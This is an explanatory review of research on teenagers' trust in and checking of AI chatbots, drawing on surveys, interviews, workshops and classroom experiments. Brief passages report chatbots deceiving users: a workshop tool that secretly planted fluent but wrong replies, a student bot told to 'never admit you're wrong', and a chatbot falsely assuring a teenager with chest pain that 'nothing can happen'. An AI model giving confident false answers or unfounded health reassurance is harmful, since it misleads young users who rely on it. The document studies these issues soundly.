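An error doesn't always reduce trust, as the Chinese middle-school students showed when they blamed their own wording. EU Kids Online thinks skill makes a difference, because its more skilled interviewees cross-checked answers and adjusted how much they relied on AI. That is plausible, but teenagers who describe careful checking also sound more skilled to an interviewer, so skill and checking weren't observed independently. Teenagers may also struggle to check answers, since children in the September study reported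 fairly strong technical skills but were weaker at evaluating online information.

Even a skilled sceptic can be wrong about what counts as an error. Francesco said chatbots are so convincing that it is hard to spot a false answer without double-checking. For example, he had asked ChatGPT why the front brake is on the right, and it gave a full explanation, although he said the front brake is really on the left. That is true of most bicycles in Italy, but on motorcycles and scooters the front brake is normally on the right, so ChatGPT had the correct side if it took him to mean one of those.

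The interviews ended in July 2025, and chatbots have since become much better at mathematics. Pupils now get fewer wrong answers, so they have fewer experiences like Sam's. If teenagers learn to check answers mainly after relying on a wrong one, fewer will learn to do so as chatbots become more accurate, and the remaining errors will be more likely to go unnoticed.

### How often trust is the reason

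In six countries, the February survey asked recent AI users why they had used it and let them choose several reasons. About 12 percent chose "Because I trust Gen AI more than other sources", compared with 43 percent who chose saving time. The share who chose trust ranged from 2 percent in Croatia to 23 percent in Switzerland.

More than one user in eight may trust AI, because the question was about motives for using it. A boy who thinks ChatGPT is always right but uses it because it is quick might tick only the box about time. EU Kids Online concluded from its interviews that most children saw generative AI as generally trustworthy and reliable.

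The Croatian figure is also less striking than it looks, because Croatian children ticked few reasons of any kind. Even the most popular reason there, making things easier, reached only 15 percent, while 62 percent of children in Estonia ticked saving time. Trust made up between 2 and 3 percent of all the reasons chosen in Croatia, Finland and Norway, and about 8 percent in Switzerland. Swiss children stand out, but the others differ less than the raw percentages suggest.

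Italy had the second-highest figure, at 14 percent. Yet *Generative AI, the new Google?*, an article about the project in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, had a headline saying that young people "express distrust". There is evidence of both trust and distrust, sometimes in the same person, as with Giulia.

EU Kids Online writes that this kind of trust is "especially evident among younger children" or those with fewer digital and critical skills. Its own figures by age don't show that:

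| Age | Used AI because they trust it more than other sources | Used AI to save time |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 13% | 18% |
| 11–12 | 8% | 25% |
| 13–14 | 10% | 41% |
| 15–16 | 13% | 51% |

The oldest group scores as high on trust as the youngest. The interviews can't support a claim about young children either, since nobody under 13 took part. Two of the most trusting statements came from Magdalena and the Latvian girl who preferred AI to Wikipedia, both 17.

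The figures could still support a weaker claim, that trust was relatively more important to the youngest children. They mentioned it almost as often as saving time, while older children gave more practical reasons. But the survey had few 9- and 10-year-old users, and the Finnish sample included nobody under 11. Judging by the numbers in each country, about half of the youngest group was probably Italian, which could have raised its score. The figures give no good reason to expect trust in AI's answers to fade during adolescence, which fits the findings of Hoehl and colleagues.

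### Health advice and its limits

In the month before the survey, 15 percent of all the children had used AI for advice on physical health or fitness, ranging from 4 percent in Malta to 23 percent in Portugal. Many interviewees set limits on using AI for health advice. Emily would ask about a sprained finger but not about cancer. Terrence, 13, from Malta, accepted AI's advice on a cold but thought it shouldn't diagnose anyone. In the Czech interviews, Oliver, 13, said he would go straight to his parents if he was worried, and ask AI only about "something minor, like if I have a runny nose."

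These are sensible limits, but they require a teenager to know in advance which complaints are minor. Kathy had pains on the left side of her chest and asked AI to reassure her, mentioning that she was only 17. By her account, it told her she would be fine and "nothing can happen". Chest pain at that age is usually harmless, so the answer may well have been right, but nobody could promise that from a typed message.

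A 13-year-old Latvian girl wrote repeatedly to a chatbot about an eye that had been blurry for a long time. Her mother feared she might lose the sight in it. The chatbot suggested things such as eye drops, and the girl thought it had helped. Another Latvian girl, 16, asked a chatbot how many ibuprofen tablets she could take in a day because she thought googling would take longer.

Markus, 15, from Norway, described questions about when a badly sprained ankle needs medical attention. In his case, the chatbot helps decide what is serious enough for a doctor, and the other teenagers' rules depend on that decision. Wiki, 16, from Poland, had seen a doctor who didn't know what was causing her symptoms, while the chatbot gave "a more detailed explanation of what it could be." A list of possible causes can be useful to take back to a doctor, but it is easy to mistake detail for accuracy, especially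 when the alternative is a doctor who admits to not knowing.

Emily was predicting what she would do, whereas Kathy was describing something she had already done. A 13-year-old girl who has never had a frightening symptom may state her rule sincerely and still break it when she gets one late at night.

### Keeping company

In the past month, 15 percent of the children had talked to AI about their worries, the same share that had asked it about health. The figure ranged from 3 percent in Ireland to 24 percent in Italy. In the Czech report, Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues found that 13 percent of 9- to 11-year-olds had talked to AI about their worries, compared with 33 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds. Girls were more likely to have done so than boys, by 26 percent to 17 percent.

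The Czech percentages are probably too high. All 2,607 respondents, including the 9-year-olds, counted as recent AI users, and no other country reached 100 percent. Half of the respondents ticked "something else", and the calculations left out anyone who skipped the question or answered "I don't know", which may have excluded some children who had never used AI. If most of those children were young, the true difference between the age groups would be larger. The Czech team nevertheless treats the 100 percent figure as a real finding, and IRTIS repeats it in its press release.

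Newer evidence from France suggests that some children confide in AI before age 13. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it.

In the interviews, Nicola, 15, from Italy, remembered summer nights when he couldn't sleep and would tell ChatGPT, "come on, keep me company". Robi, 13, also from Italy, asked a chatbot how it was. It replied that it was there if he felt like chatting, and he decided to. He doesn't mention believing beforehand that the chatbot cared about him.

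The teenagers value a chatbot because it is available at night, doesn't tell their friends and, as Sebastián, 13, said in a Czech interview, won't judge them as a person might. Most of these accounts don't depend on believing that it has feelings. Elena, 15, from Italy, doubted that its advice about a fight with a friend would help her, but noted that it is available around the clock. A Latvian girl of 15 knew she would never meet the actor Glen Powell but enjoyed chatting with an imitation of him, saying "even if it's artificial intelligence, it really helps". Like the users in *Generative Confidants*, she already knows that she is using AI, so teaching her this would add nothing.

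EU Kids Online describes this use more as a way to make up for missing company in hard times than as a pastime. The quotations only partly support this. Nicola mentioned "mental health stuff" and boredom in the same sentence, and Ethan, 15, from the UK, was imagining a time when all his friends were on holiday. Some interviewees wanted a person for anything important. Marika finds it easier to tell secrets to something that isn't alive, but she would still rather chat with a friend, partly because she doesn't understand half the words the AI uses.

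### What interviews can show about reliance

The interviews are useful for showing how beliefs fit together in one person, such as Giulia's distrust of ChatGPT's arithmetic and her admiration for its research. They also show where a survey question would need to be more precise. If a survey asked whether a chatbot keeps secrets, Sara might say yes, thinking of whether her classmates would find out, while Amelia might say no, thinking of the company.

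The interviews can't show how common any of these beliefs is. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, all of them had used AI, and the survey didn't ask about verification, objectivity or secrecy. The February report doesn't match individual interviewees to survey answers either. The only requirement was occasional use, so the sample may include few teenagers like those who post online that they can't stop using a companion chatbot.

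The interviews are even weaker evidence of what teenagers do. Giulia told a researcher, "I always check," but most pupils know which answer adults hope to hear. Eliška, 16, from the Czech Republic, was not too embarrassed to admit that she had ChatGPT rewrite her classmates' reports and submitted the result unchanged. But neither girl's account shows how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, which would take a test with known answers.

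It is also unclear whether the beliefs came before the habits. A pupil who uses ChatGPT because it is quick may never have wondered how it works until an interviewer asks, and may then answer "it analyses all the links" because that sounds like a respectable reason.

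## What students think makes a chatbot trustworthy when they build one

Teenagers who build a chatbot have to decide how it should behave before any interviewer asks what they think of it. Ozturk and colleagues used these decisions to study students' ideas about trust. In workshops they described in September 2026, 115 students aged about 8 to 18 made 119 chatbots. Most of the students were in elementary school, 24 were aged 10 to 13, and 15 were aged 14 to 18.

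The researchers relied on teachers' notes rather than interviews for the youngest children. One teacher described a child who couldn't trust a character from a class story because the character had eaten a whole picnic. The evidence about teenagers comes from the two older groups.

### Four sliders and some planted errors

Students wrote a purpose, a personality and a set of rules for their chatbot. They also set four sliders to low, medium or high:

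| Slider | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Hedges, as in "I'm not sure, but..." | States answers flatly, as in "The answer is..." |
| Transparency | Gives answers without context | Adds its limits, sources and any uncertainty |
| Formality | Casual | Formal and precise |
| Assertiveness | Defers to a user who disagrees | Keeps its answer unless the user produces a source against it |

The software turned each setting into written instructions for the language model, so the confidence slider controlled how sure an answer sounded, which is different from how likely it was to be right. To help students notice the difference, the researchers put a separate bar beside each reply that showed the model's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 100.

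They also planted errors in the chatbot's replies. A second model graded what the student had written for clarity, coherence and how specific its limits were. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to sound fluent but be wrong. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and the errors stopped once the grades improved.

That makes some of the students' conclusions hard to interpret. One of the younger students, whose chatbot kept making things up, added a rule to "always double-check information before telling it to the user". The student said this "helped a lot", and had seen the words "double check the information" in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But a more specific rule may simply have raised the grade and switched off the planted errors. Clear instructions can also improve an ordinary chatbot's answers, but they can't switch off its errors in this way, so a student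 could leave the workshop with too much faith in them.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes another way to plant errors, in a version of the tool for young children. Instructors inserted factual errors into selected replies and asked the children to check those replies against a text they had read.

### How settings differed by age

The younger group set confidence higher, with an average of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.29 for the older group. The older group set transparency higher. The published averages and standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary) are enough to work out how many chatbots had each setting:

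| | Ages 10–13 (58 chatbots) | Ages 14–18 (17 chatbots) |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 40 (69%) | 6 (35%) |
| Medium confidence | 14 (24%) | 10 (59%) |
| Low confidence | 4 (7%) | 1 (6%) |
| High transparency | 23 (40%) | 10 (59%) |
| Medium transparency | 28 (48%) | 7 (41%) |
| Low transparency | 7 (12%) | 0 |

Some of the younger students built joke chatbots that gave wrong answers very confidently, which could have raised their average. But jokes don't explain the whole difference, because the gap was wider among chatbots for schoolwork (2.69 compared with 2.13). Younger students seem to have wanted even a maths tutor to sound certain.

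We can't conclude much about teenagers in general from numbers this small. If six of the older students had moved the confidence slider up one step, the difference would have disappeared. Most of the younger students built at least two chatbots, so the 58 chatbots don't represent 58 separate opinions. Medium was also the default, so students may have chosen it deliberately or simply left it unchanged.

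The groups differed in more than age. The younger students spent two days together at a summer camp, while the older ones met online once a week and had more time to think between sessions. With these differences and only 24 and 15 students in the groups, the study can't show that growing older makes teenagers prefer a more cautious chatbot, but it can describe what these students did and suggest ideas for a larger study.

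### A wrong chatbot that does its job

Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots in the younger group were meant to give incorrect or nonsensical answers. One student's instructions included "Never admit you're wrong". Another student made one chatbot for science and one for false answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

The student's answer makes sense if "trustworthy" means predictable. The student knew the chatbot's answers were false and couldn't be misled by them, though someone who didn't know could be. The interviewer had also asked how trustworthy "your chatbot" was, so the student may have been judging whether it worked as built. A student who gives this answer might still object if ChatGPT got a date wrong in a history essay.

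Ozturk and colleagues suggest that some younger students judge a chatbot's trustworthiness by whether it fulfils its purpose. They quote only one student who called a deliberately wrong chatbot trustworthy, so the view may have been uncommon. These students also didn't necessarily confuse confidence with accuracy. One of them clearly understood that a confident answer can be false. That student turned confidence and assertiveness "way up" on a chatbot designed to be wrong, but chose medium confidence for a schoolwork chatbot so that users could correct it.

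The chatbots also often failed to do the job students had designed them for. The researchers had an AI model rate 1,568 exchanges for how well the replies matched the students' designs. It rated only 45 percent of the replies as adequately serving the chatbot's stated purpose, and the younger group's hobby chatbots matched their designs least well overall. Some low ratings may be unfair, since replying to "hello" gives a maths tutor little chance to teach maths. Even so, students who trusted a chatbot for doing what they had built it to do may have overestimated how often it did so.

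### Why older students wanted a chatbot to admit its limits

Older students more often tied trust to whether a chatbot admitted its limits. One student thought that lowering confidence and raising transparency made a chatbot more trustworthy. Another set the confidence and assertiveness sliders high and found the chatbot "kind of stubborn" when corrected. With both sliders in the middle, it changed its answer when corrected.

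An explanation is a better basis for trust than a confident tone, because a user can check it. But a chatbot that readily accepts a correct objection may accept a mistaken one too. The student with the stubborn chatbot already knew the right answer. Someone who doesn't know it can't tell whether the chatbot has fixed an error or accepted a mistaken objection. Statements of uncertainty help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

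A third student wanted to give a physics chatbot textbooks to draw on and restrict it to the topics in the course, a plan that didn't depend on tone. Textbooks make the chatbot's answers easier to check, though they don't guarantee that the answers are correct.

### What changed over the workshop

Both groups rated their own understanding of AI more highly afterwards. On a scale that apparently ran from −2 to 2, the younger students' average rose from 0.75 to 1.39, and the older students' rose from 0.93 to 1.55. Confidence in building a trustworthy chatbot rose more, from 0.10 to 1.06 among the younger students and from 0.49 to 1.49 among the older ones.

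The items asked students whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand how chatbots work", so they measured how much students felt they knew. In Common Sense Media's survey, that feeling was a poor guide to actual knowledge. The workshop survey also included a knowledge test, with a question about how a chatbot completes "The capital of France is...", but the paper doesn't report the scores. The study had no comparison group that skipped the workshop.

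On one item, students reported whether they sometimes treated chatbots as if the chatbots had human feelings or thoughts. Agreement rose slightly in both groups, although the change could easily be due to chance. Even a real rise wouldn't necessarily mean that students were doing this more, because a student who has just learned about anthropomorphism may be quicker to notice it in herself.

The older students had a lesson explaining that AI has no feelings, even when it sounds as if it does. Interviewers later asked whether the lesson had changed how they talked to chatbots, and whether their use of AI outside the workshop had changed. Ozturk and colleagues report no answers to either question, so their study can't show whether the lesson changed how these teenagers used chatbots in their own lives.

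### Knowing it is a machine and treating it socially

*Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how young people behave with an unfamiliar chatbot. In April 2023, 24 pupils aged 10 to 14 came to a science museum and used ChatGPT in small groups for 10 to 15 minutes. Only three mentioned knowing anything about it beforehand.

Four of the nine groups mostly tested what ChatGPT knew, three mostly treated it as a peer, and two were more interested in what it wrote. One 10-year-old asked it about science and said, "It feels good to talk to someone who's actually as smart as me". A group of girls asked how it was feeling and whether it liked the name Chad. The researchers had introduced ChatGPT as a chatbot that could hold conversations "just like humans", which may have encouraged these questions.

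Another participant predicted, "It'll say I don't have any feelings". Belghith and colleagues took this as a sign that the participant understood that AI has no human feelings. But the participant was only predicting the chatbot's reply, and could have expected that reply without believing it.

Lists of misconceptions about chatbots can quickly go out of date. One pupil in the study thought that ChatGPT had to search the web, which the researchers counted as an error. That was fair for the version in the museum, but many chatbots now do search the web. The museum version also made mistakes that would be unusual today, such as giving 33,120 instead of 26,640 when multiplying 1, 2, 3, 8 and 555.

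The mixture of knowledge and social behavior has persisted since that version of ChatGPT. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2022 to 2025 and found the mixture, which they call "dual consciousness", in eight of them. For example, a child may explain that people programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favorite color is.

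A child can know what a chatbot is and still talk to it like a person. People learn to greet, thank and ask questions before they ever use a chatbot, and they can apply the same habits to one without deciding whether anything is listening. Jayathilake and Ma compare the child's attitude to suspending disbelief, as people do when they care about a character in a film. Treating a chatbot as a person also gives a child a ready explanation when it stops working. Some children said that a silent chatbot was tired, hungry or scared.

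The review connects this behavior to the three influences that Epley and colleagues described. A chatbot's voice or use of "I" brings people to mind, its encouraging replies appeal to the need for company, and its helpful guidance makes it easier to predict. Ten studies used animals, trees or other nonhuman characters, and children still treated them as humanlike. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone is enough to cause this. However, several of those characters also had faces, voices or moving bodies, so the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation.

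In the studies so far, how young people understand and treat chatbots changes with age. Studies that included children from about age 7 upwards described them recognizing a chatbot's standard disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model". Accounts of children confiding in chatbots also came from these ages. Romantic relationships with chatbots and deliberate attempts to upset them appeared only in research on adolescents. Older users may so understand chatbots better and still treat them more emotionally, and some become attached despite what they know.

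The evidence for these age differences is weak. The findings on romance and deliberate abuse both come from a single study. When a study covered several age groups, the reviewers assigned its findings to all of them, even if only the older children had behaved that way. They also say that dual consciousness is "largely absent" before age 7, although their table lists two of its four forms at that age. Most of the studies lasted one or a few sessions, so they can't show how a child's ideas change over the years.

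Teachers can infer little about a student's beliefs about a chatbot from how politely the student treats it. A girl who thanks ChatGPT may think it appreciates the thanks, or she may thank it out of habit.

### Does AI literacy teaching change beliefs or behavior?

The most informative classroom study comes from France. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they fail. The pupils also practised judging whether a question gave the chatbot enough information, evaluating its reply and asking again. Two days later, 76 of them solved six science problems with a chatbot, as did 40 pupils who hadn't attended the workshop.

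Each problem came with a suggested question to type in. Half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
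| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop differed most from those who hadn't in their follow-up questions, and they also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately. But they still accepted about half of the incomplete questions, and their scores were only slightly higher. Pupils who hadn't attended often did worse when they replaced a complete question with their own, so telling teenagers to rewrite every question would be poor advice.

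Clerc and colleagues found no reliable change in pupils' attitudes in any of the six areas of their questionnaire, which included trust in chatbots and how useful pupils thought them. Pupils' answers also didn't predict how well they did on the problems. A pupil can evidently learn to question a chatbot more without reporting less trust in it. But the questionnaire didn't test whether pupils understood how a language model produces text, so the workshop may have changed their beliefs about that.

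The comparison has weaknesses. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability. The researchers had to leave out 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test. They didn't test whether pupils checked facts against other sources, or whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

An experiment in Estonia had a less encouraging result, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). Thirty-six high-school students aged 18 and 19 each read one of two randomly assigned texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other gave only a general introduction. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

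Students who read the fuller text accepted 49 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37 percent of the right answers, compared with 19 percent. These rates work out to about 4.6 correct decisions out of 8 with the fuller text and 5.0 without it, compared with an average of 4 from random guessing.

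The students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. But they became more likely to reject its good answers, and they did not clearly get better at spotting bad ones. Puppart and Aru studied so few students that they could have missed a small benefit.

The French pupils may have done better because part of their two-hour workshop was hands-on practice with a chatbot, whereas the Estonian students only read a text for about four minutes. Students can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing what to do with the answer on the screen. But the studies also differed in the students' ages, tasks and measures of success, so they don't prove that practice made the difference.

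Studies of other learners also suggest that trust in AI does not necessarily fall as knowledge of it grows. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did. Trust fell in both groups, possibly because both had heard about AI's limitations. Han followed 23 learners of unspecified age through a course that used ChatGPT. Their trust in it rose, as did their privacy concerns and their tendency to see it as humanlike. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the lessons or simply using ChatGPT caused these changes.

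None of these studies tested whether teaching reduces emotional reliance. Larger trials are under way or have yet to report their main results, but they may not show whether teaching changes behavior either. *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI* describes a randomized trial with 1,500 pupils in urban China that measures their awareness of ethical problems. Another Chinese trial, *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, will ask pupils in grades 7 and 8 about their attitudes to AI and follow their adoption of technology for three months. In the French study, a questionnaire about attitudes would have missed most of what the workshop changed.

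## Do teenagers check a chatbot's answers?

Teenagers' reasons for trusting a chatbot may affect whether they check its answers. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, the December 2025 study of Chinese students, measured trust but not checking, though it gives some idea of why the students trust chatbots.

### What predicted trust in Shanghai

The researchers used survey responses from 152 students at one junior high school and two high schools in Shanghai, with an average age of just under 16. Students rated 12 statements about trusting chatbots, such as "I believe that chatbots will act in my best interest". They also answered questions about four characteristics that the researchers expected to affect trust:

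| Characteristic | What the questions covered | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Coping with stress and setbacks | 0.18 |
| Ego identity | Having a settled sense of who one is | 0.13 |
| AI literacy | Students' own view of their AI knowledge, skills and attitudes | 0.10 |
| Social anxiety | Fear of being judged, and unease in company | −0.04 |

All four correlations are weak, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Only resilience was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in trust. Even that result could be due to chance, because if none of the four characteristics were related to trust, there would still be a nearly one-in-five chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

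Gender mattered more. Boys trusted chatbots more than girls did, and gender accounted for about 9 percent of the variation. Socially anxious students trusted chatbots less if they were older than about 16 and a half, but the researchers looked at age only after the main results were weak, so a new study would need to confirm this. The exact age means little because it is where the pattern became detectable in this sample.

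The study describes the students' trust as relatively high, but only the interviews support this. The average survey score was 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, almost exactly the midpoint.

Fifteen of the same students, aged 16 to 19, volunteered to be interviewed. They used chatbots mostly for schoolwork and trusted them because they considered the chatbots faster and more capable than themselves. One 16-year-old imagined choosing option B in a test without being sure. If "the chatbot tells me the answer is D, I'll definitely believe it," she said. Believing it makes sense if the chatbot does better than she does on questions she finds hard, but she had been using chatbots for less than a month, so she had little experience to judge that by.

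Fourteen of the 15 had received poor answers. A chatbot had given one 18-year-old references that didn't exist when she was writing essays. When a chatbot keeps getting something wrong, she opens a new chat and rephrases the question. If the answers differ, she can tell there is a problem. HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT switched between "true" and "false" when researchers repeated the same question. But two matching answers can share the same mistake, so asking again is a weaker check than looking the answer up in a book.

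Most interviewees thought they understood AI fairly well, but when the researchers pressed them on how it works, they could offer only descriptions such as "it can chat" or "it can answer questions". The survey's AI literacy score therefore probably measured confidence more than knowledge, and its weak correlation with trust doesn't show whether actually understanding AI would make students trust it more or less. The 18-year-old with the false references thought that if she understood the system better, "I might trust it more."

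### From a belief to an unchecked answer

In *From Efficiency to Meaning*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific belief. In July and August 2025, they held seven online workshops with 23 American teenagers aged 14 to 17, recruited from summer programs in subjects such as healthcare and computer science. The teenagers imagined that their mother had just learned she had celiac disease, in which eating gluten damages the intestine. They asked ChatGPT questions and then designed AI tools that might help her.

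Brian, 15, thought AI looks up information on the internet. "It doesn't generate its own information obviously," he said, then added, less certainly, "I hope it's not making up stuff about restaurants."

A language model such as ChatGPT can produce a convincing sentence about a gluten-free menu that appears on no web page. Suppose Brian believes that ChatGPT only passes on what it finds, and he asks it where his mother can safely eat. If the answer mentions a gluten-free menu, he would assume it came from a web page, perhaps the restaurant's own. Restaurants usually know what they serve, so he could reasonably conclude that opening the page would be a waste of time.

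It isn't clear that Brian would have gone that far. Lee and colleagues write that his misunderstanding "could inflate his trust", but they didn't measure whether it did. Brian also complained that ChatGPT "didn't give its sources", so he couldn't tell whether everything was accurate. His belief that answers come from web pages may even have encouraged that doubt, since it gave him a reason to ask which pages.

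Asking a chatbot for sources helps check an answer only if the teenager opens them, because a chatbot can invent a link or cite a real page that doesn't support the claim. Lee and colleagues found that many of the teenagers seemed unaware of invented links. John, 16, asked ChatGPT what resources it had used, and the reply increased his trust. Samuel, also 16, asks it for proof, and "it'll give you the websites". He sometimes also checks by searching Google. A teenager who asks for sources but never opens them may become more confident in an answer without learning whether it is true.

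Several participants said they would see a doctor before acting on anything serious. But they were responding to hypothetical situations, and might act differently if their mother were really ill, or if they had to decide whether to phone a restaurant with the family already in the car.

### What students do with wrong answers

Early research mostly recorded what children said about ChatGPT's mistakes. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues held workshops with 26 middle-school girls. The girls trusted ChatGPT too much at first, then became disillusioned when the researchers deliberately showed them its errors. Disillusionment can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't teach them to tell good answers from bad ones. Some errors are hard to see even when ChatGPT shows its working. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes children who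 trusted a wrong multiplication because the steps looked logical.

In an experiment in Estonia, Puppart and Aru measured how often 36 students accepted ChatGPT's answers to maths puzzles. The students accepted 52 percent of the wrong answers and 72 percent of the right ones, so they did distinguish between them, though not well. All but two students accepted at least one wrong answer, and three-quarters rejected at least one right one.

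Some of the mistakes were easy to see. In a puzzle about weighing five objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students used its answer anyway. In another puzzle, four girls were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14 in some order. ChatGPT gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 students accepted the result. The students may have skipped the working or read it without noticing the mistake, and the experiment can't show which.

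Students who spent longer deciding accepted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru connect with slower, more careful thinking. But students who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them. Perhaps some students took longer because they were trying to solve the puzzles themselves, and then trusted their own result over ChatGPT's whether or not theirs was correct.

Rejecting a wrong answer also didn't help much by itself. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, each time choosing from the four other options. They chose the right one 22 times, or 32 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. On one puzzle, 18 students rejected the wrong answer and only one found the right one.

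*Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) studied 19 students who used ChatGPT in high-school laboratory work. It found that the students needed to know the underlying physics before they could judge whether ChatGPT's answers were trustworthy.

The French classroom experiments tested a different weakness in chatbot answers, because most of the poor ones were vague or incomplete. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT to explore six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question, sometimes a vague one, as in the later study by Clerc and colleagues. Pupils rated every reply from 1 to 3, and the researchers judged the same replies separately.

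Pupils gave a 2 or 3 to 71 percent of the replies that the researchers considered poor and to 76 percent of the good ones. A 2 meant that the information was "general/incomplete", which is a fair description of a vague reply, so the similar percentages may not mean that pupils couldn't tell poor replies from good ones. Counting only the 3s would have better measured how many pupils were fooled.

Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked any follow-up questions, and they asked 22 in total. Even when pupils correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they asked for more only about a third of the time. On average, they solved half of the six problems, although ChatGPT could have helped them solve all six. They may not have cared much about the task because the researchers were not their teachers, but pupils don't always try hard on homework either.

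By contrast, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study not specifically about teenagers, concluded that the students it studied were not over-relying on AI. It examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 46 of them, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13.

The counts alone don't justify that conclusion, because a chatbot that is usually right gives students few chances to follow bad advice. Following 13 wrong answers would be a terrible record if the chatbot had given 15, but quite a good one if it had given 100. This is why, of the two fractions that describe Ada, Ben and Cleo, one divides by the number of wrong answers given and the other by the number of right answers.

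Unchecked answers can also affect what students learn. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a study of 153 Taiwanese high-school students on a six-week programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks scored lower on the final test than those who didn't, and felt less capable. The study's researchers blamed unclear explanations, errors and overreliance, but this is their interpretation. Even correct code from the chatbot could have lowered scores by leaving students with less practice.

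### Do beliefs predict who notices?

Before giving pupils the science problems, Abdelghani and colleagues asked them 24 questions about AI, on topics such as trust, usefulness and fairness. Pupils with more positive general attitudes to AI were worse at recognizing vague suggested questions and at judging ChatGPT's replies. Pupils who thought AI was less fair or less useful, or that it took more effort to use, asked more follow-up questions.

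Pupils who were more confident that they knew the subject judged the chatbot's replies less accurately. This is consistent with the physics study, because a pupil can feel confident about electricity without knowing much about it.

These results support the idea that enthusiasm makes pupils less careful, but the later French experiment didn't reproduce them. Clerc and colleagues gave 116 pupils a version of the same questionnaire and similar science problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable link between any of the attitudes and how pupils used the chatbot. With only 63 pupils and many possible comparisons, the first study could easily have found some links by chance. The later study is larger, but two-thirds of its pupils had attended a workshop on questioning chatbots, which could have weakened an existing link.

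Neither study included a question about how pupils thought a chatbot gets its answers, so neither can show whether a belief like Brian's leads to less checking. The Estonian experiment can't show this either, because it didn't record what students believed before they read about ChatGPT. Researchers could test this directly by asking teenagers where a chatbot's answers come from, giving them a mixture of true and false answers, and recording which ones they look up.

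Such a test might still find only a weak connection, because teenagers don't always act on their judgement. Correcting a belief won't change much if the pupil already recognises a poor suggestion but uses it anyway. When the French pupils in the first experiment considered a suggested question poor, they still used it 76 percent of the time. The question was already printed on the sheet, and writing a better one took effort.

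### When a chatbot sounds unsure

Some researchers think students trust chatbots too much because the answers sound confident. An opinion article in Education Week (2025) calls this tone "a likely culprit" in discussing a pilot study in which students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. The French and Estonian experiments didn't vary the tone, so they didn't test this explanation.

If confidence is the problem, a chatbot could begin doubtful answers with "I'm not sure, but". Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a pupil checks only the 20 that sound unsure:

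| Where the chatbot sounds unsure | Errors among the 20 answers checked |
|---|---|
| Mostly on wrong answers | 8 of 10 |
| At random | about 2 of 10 |

In the first case, the pupil finds most of the errors by checking only 20 of the 100 answers. In the second, checking the 20 answers that carry the phrase works no better than checking 20 at random. A chatbot that sounds unsure about everything doesn't help either, because the pupil has to check all 100 answers or start ignoring the warning. The phrase can also discourage pupils from using a correct answer.

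Most of the evidence on warnings and signs of uncertainty comes from research that wasn't about teenagers. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* cites a large experiment by Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral in which signs of uncertainty changed how much people trusted AI search results. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since people can also become more suspicious of correct answers. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify a chatbot's answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance. This result is more useful, but a reminder to check everything is different from a sign that a chatbot is uncertain about one answer.

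Telling people to be suspicious can backfire. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified geometric shapes with help from an AI system whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it. The task was unlike homework, but the result resembles the one in Estonia, where students who read about ChatGPT's limits mainly rejected more of its good answers.

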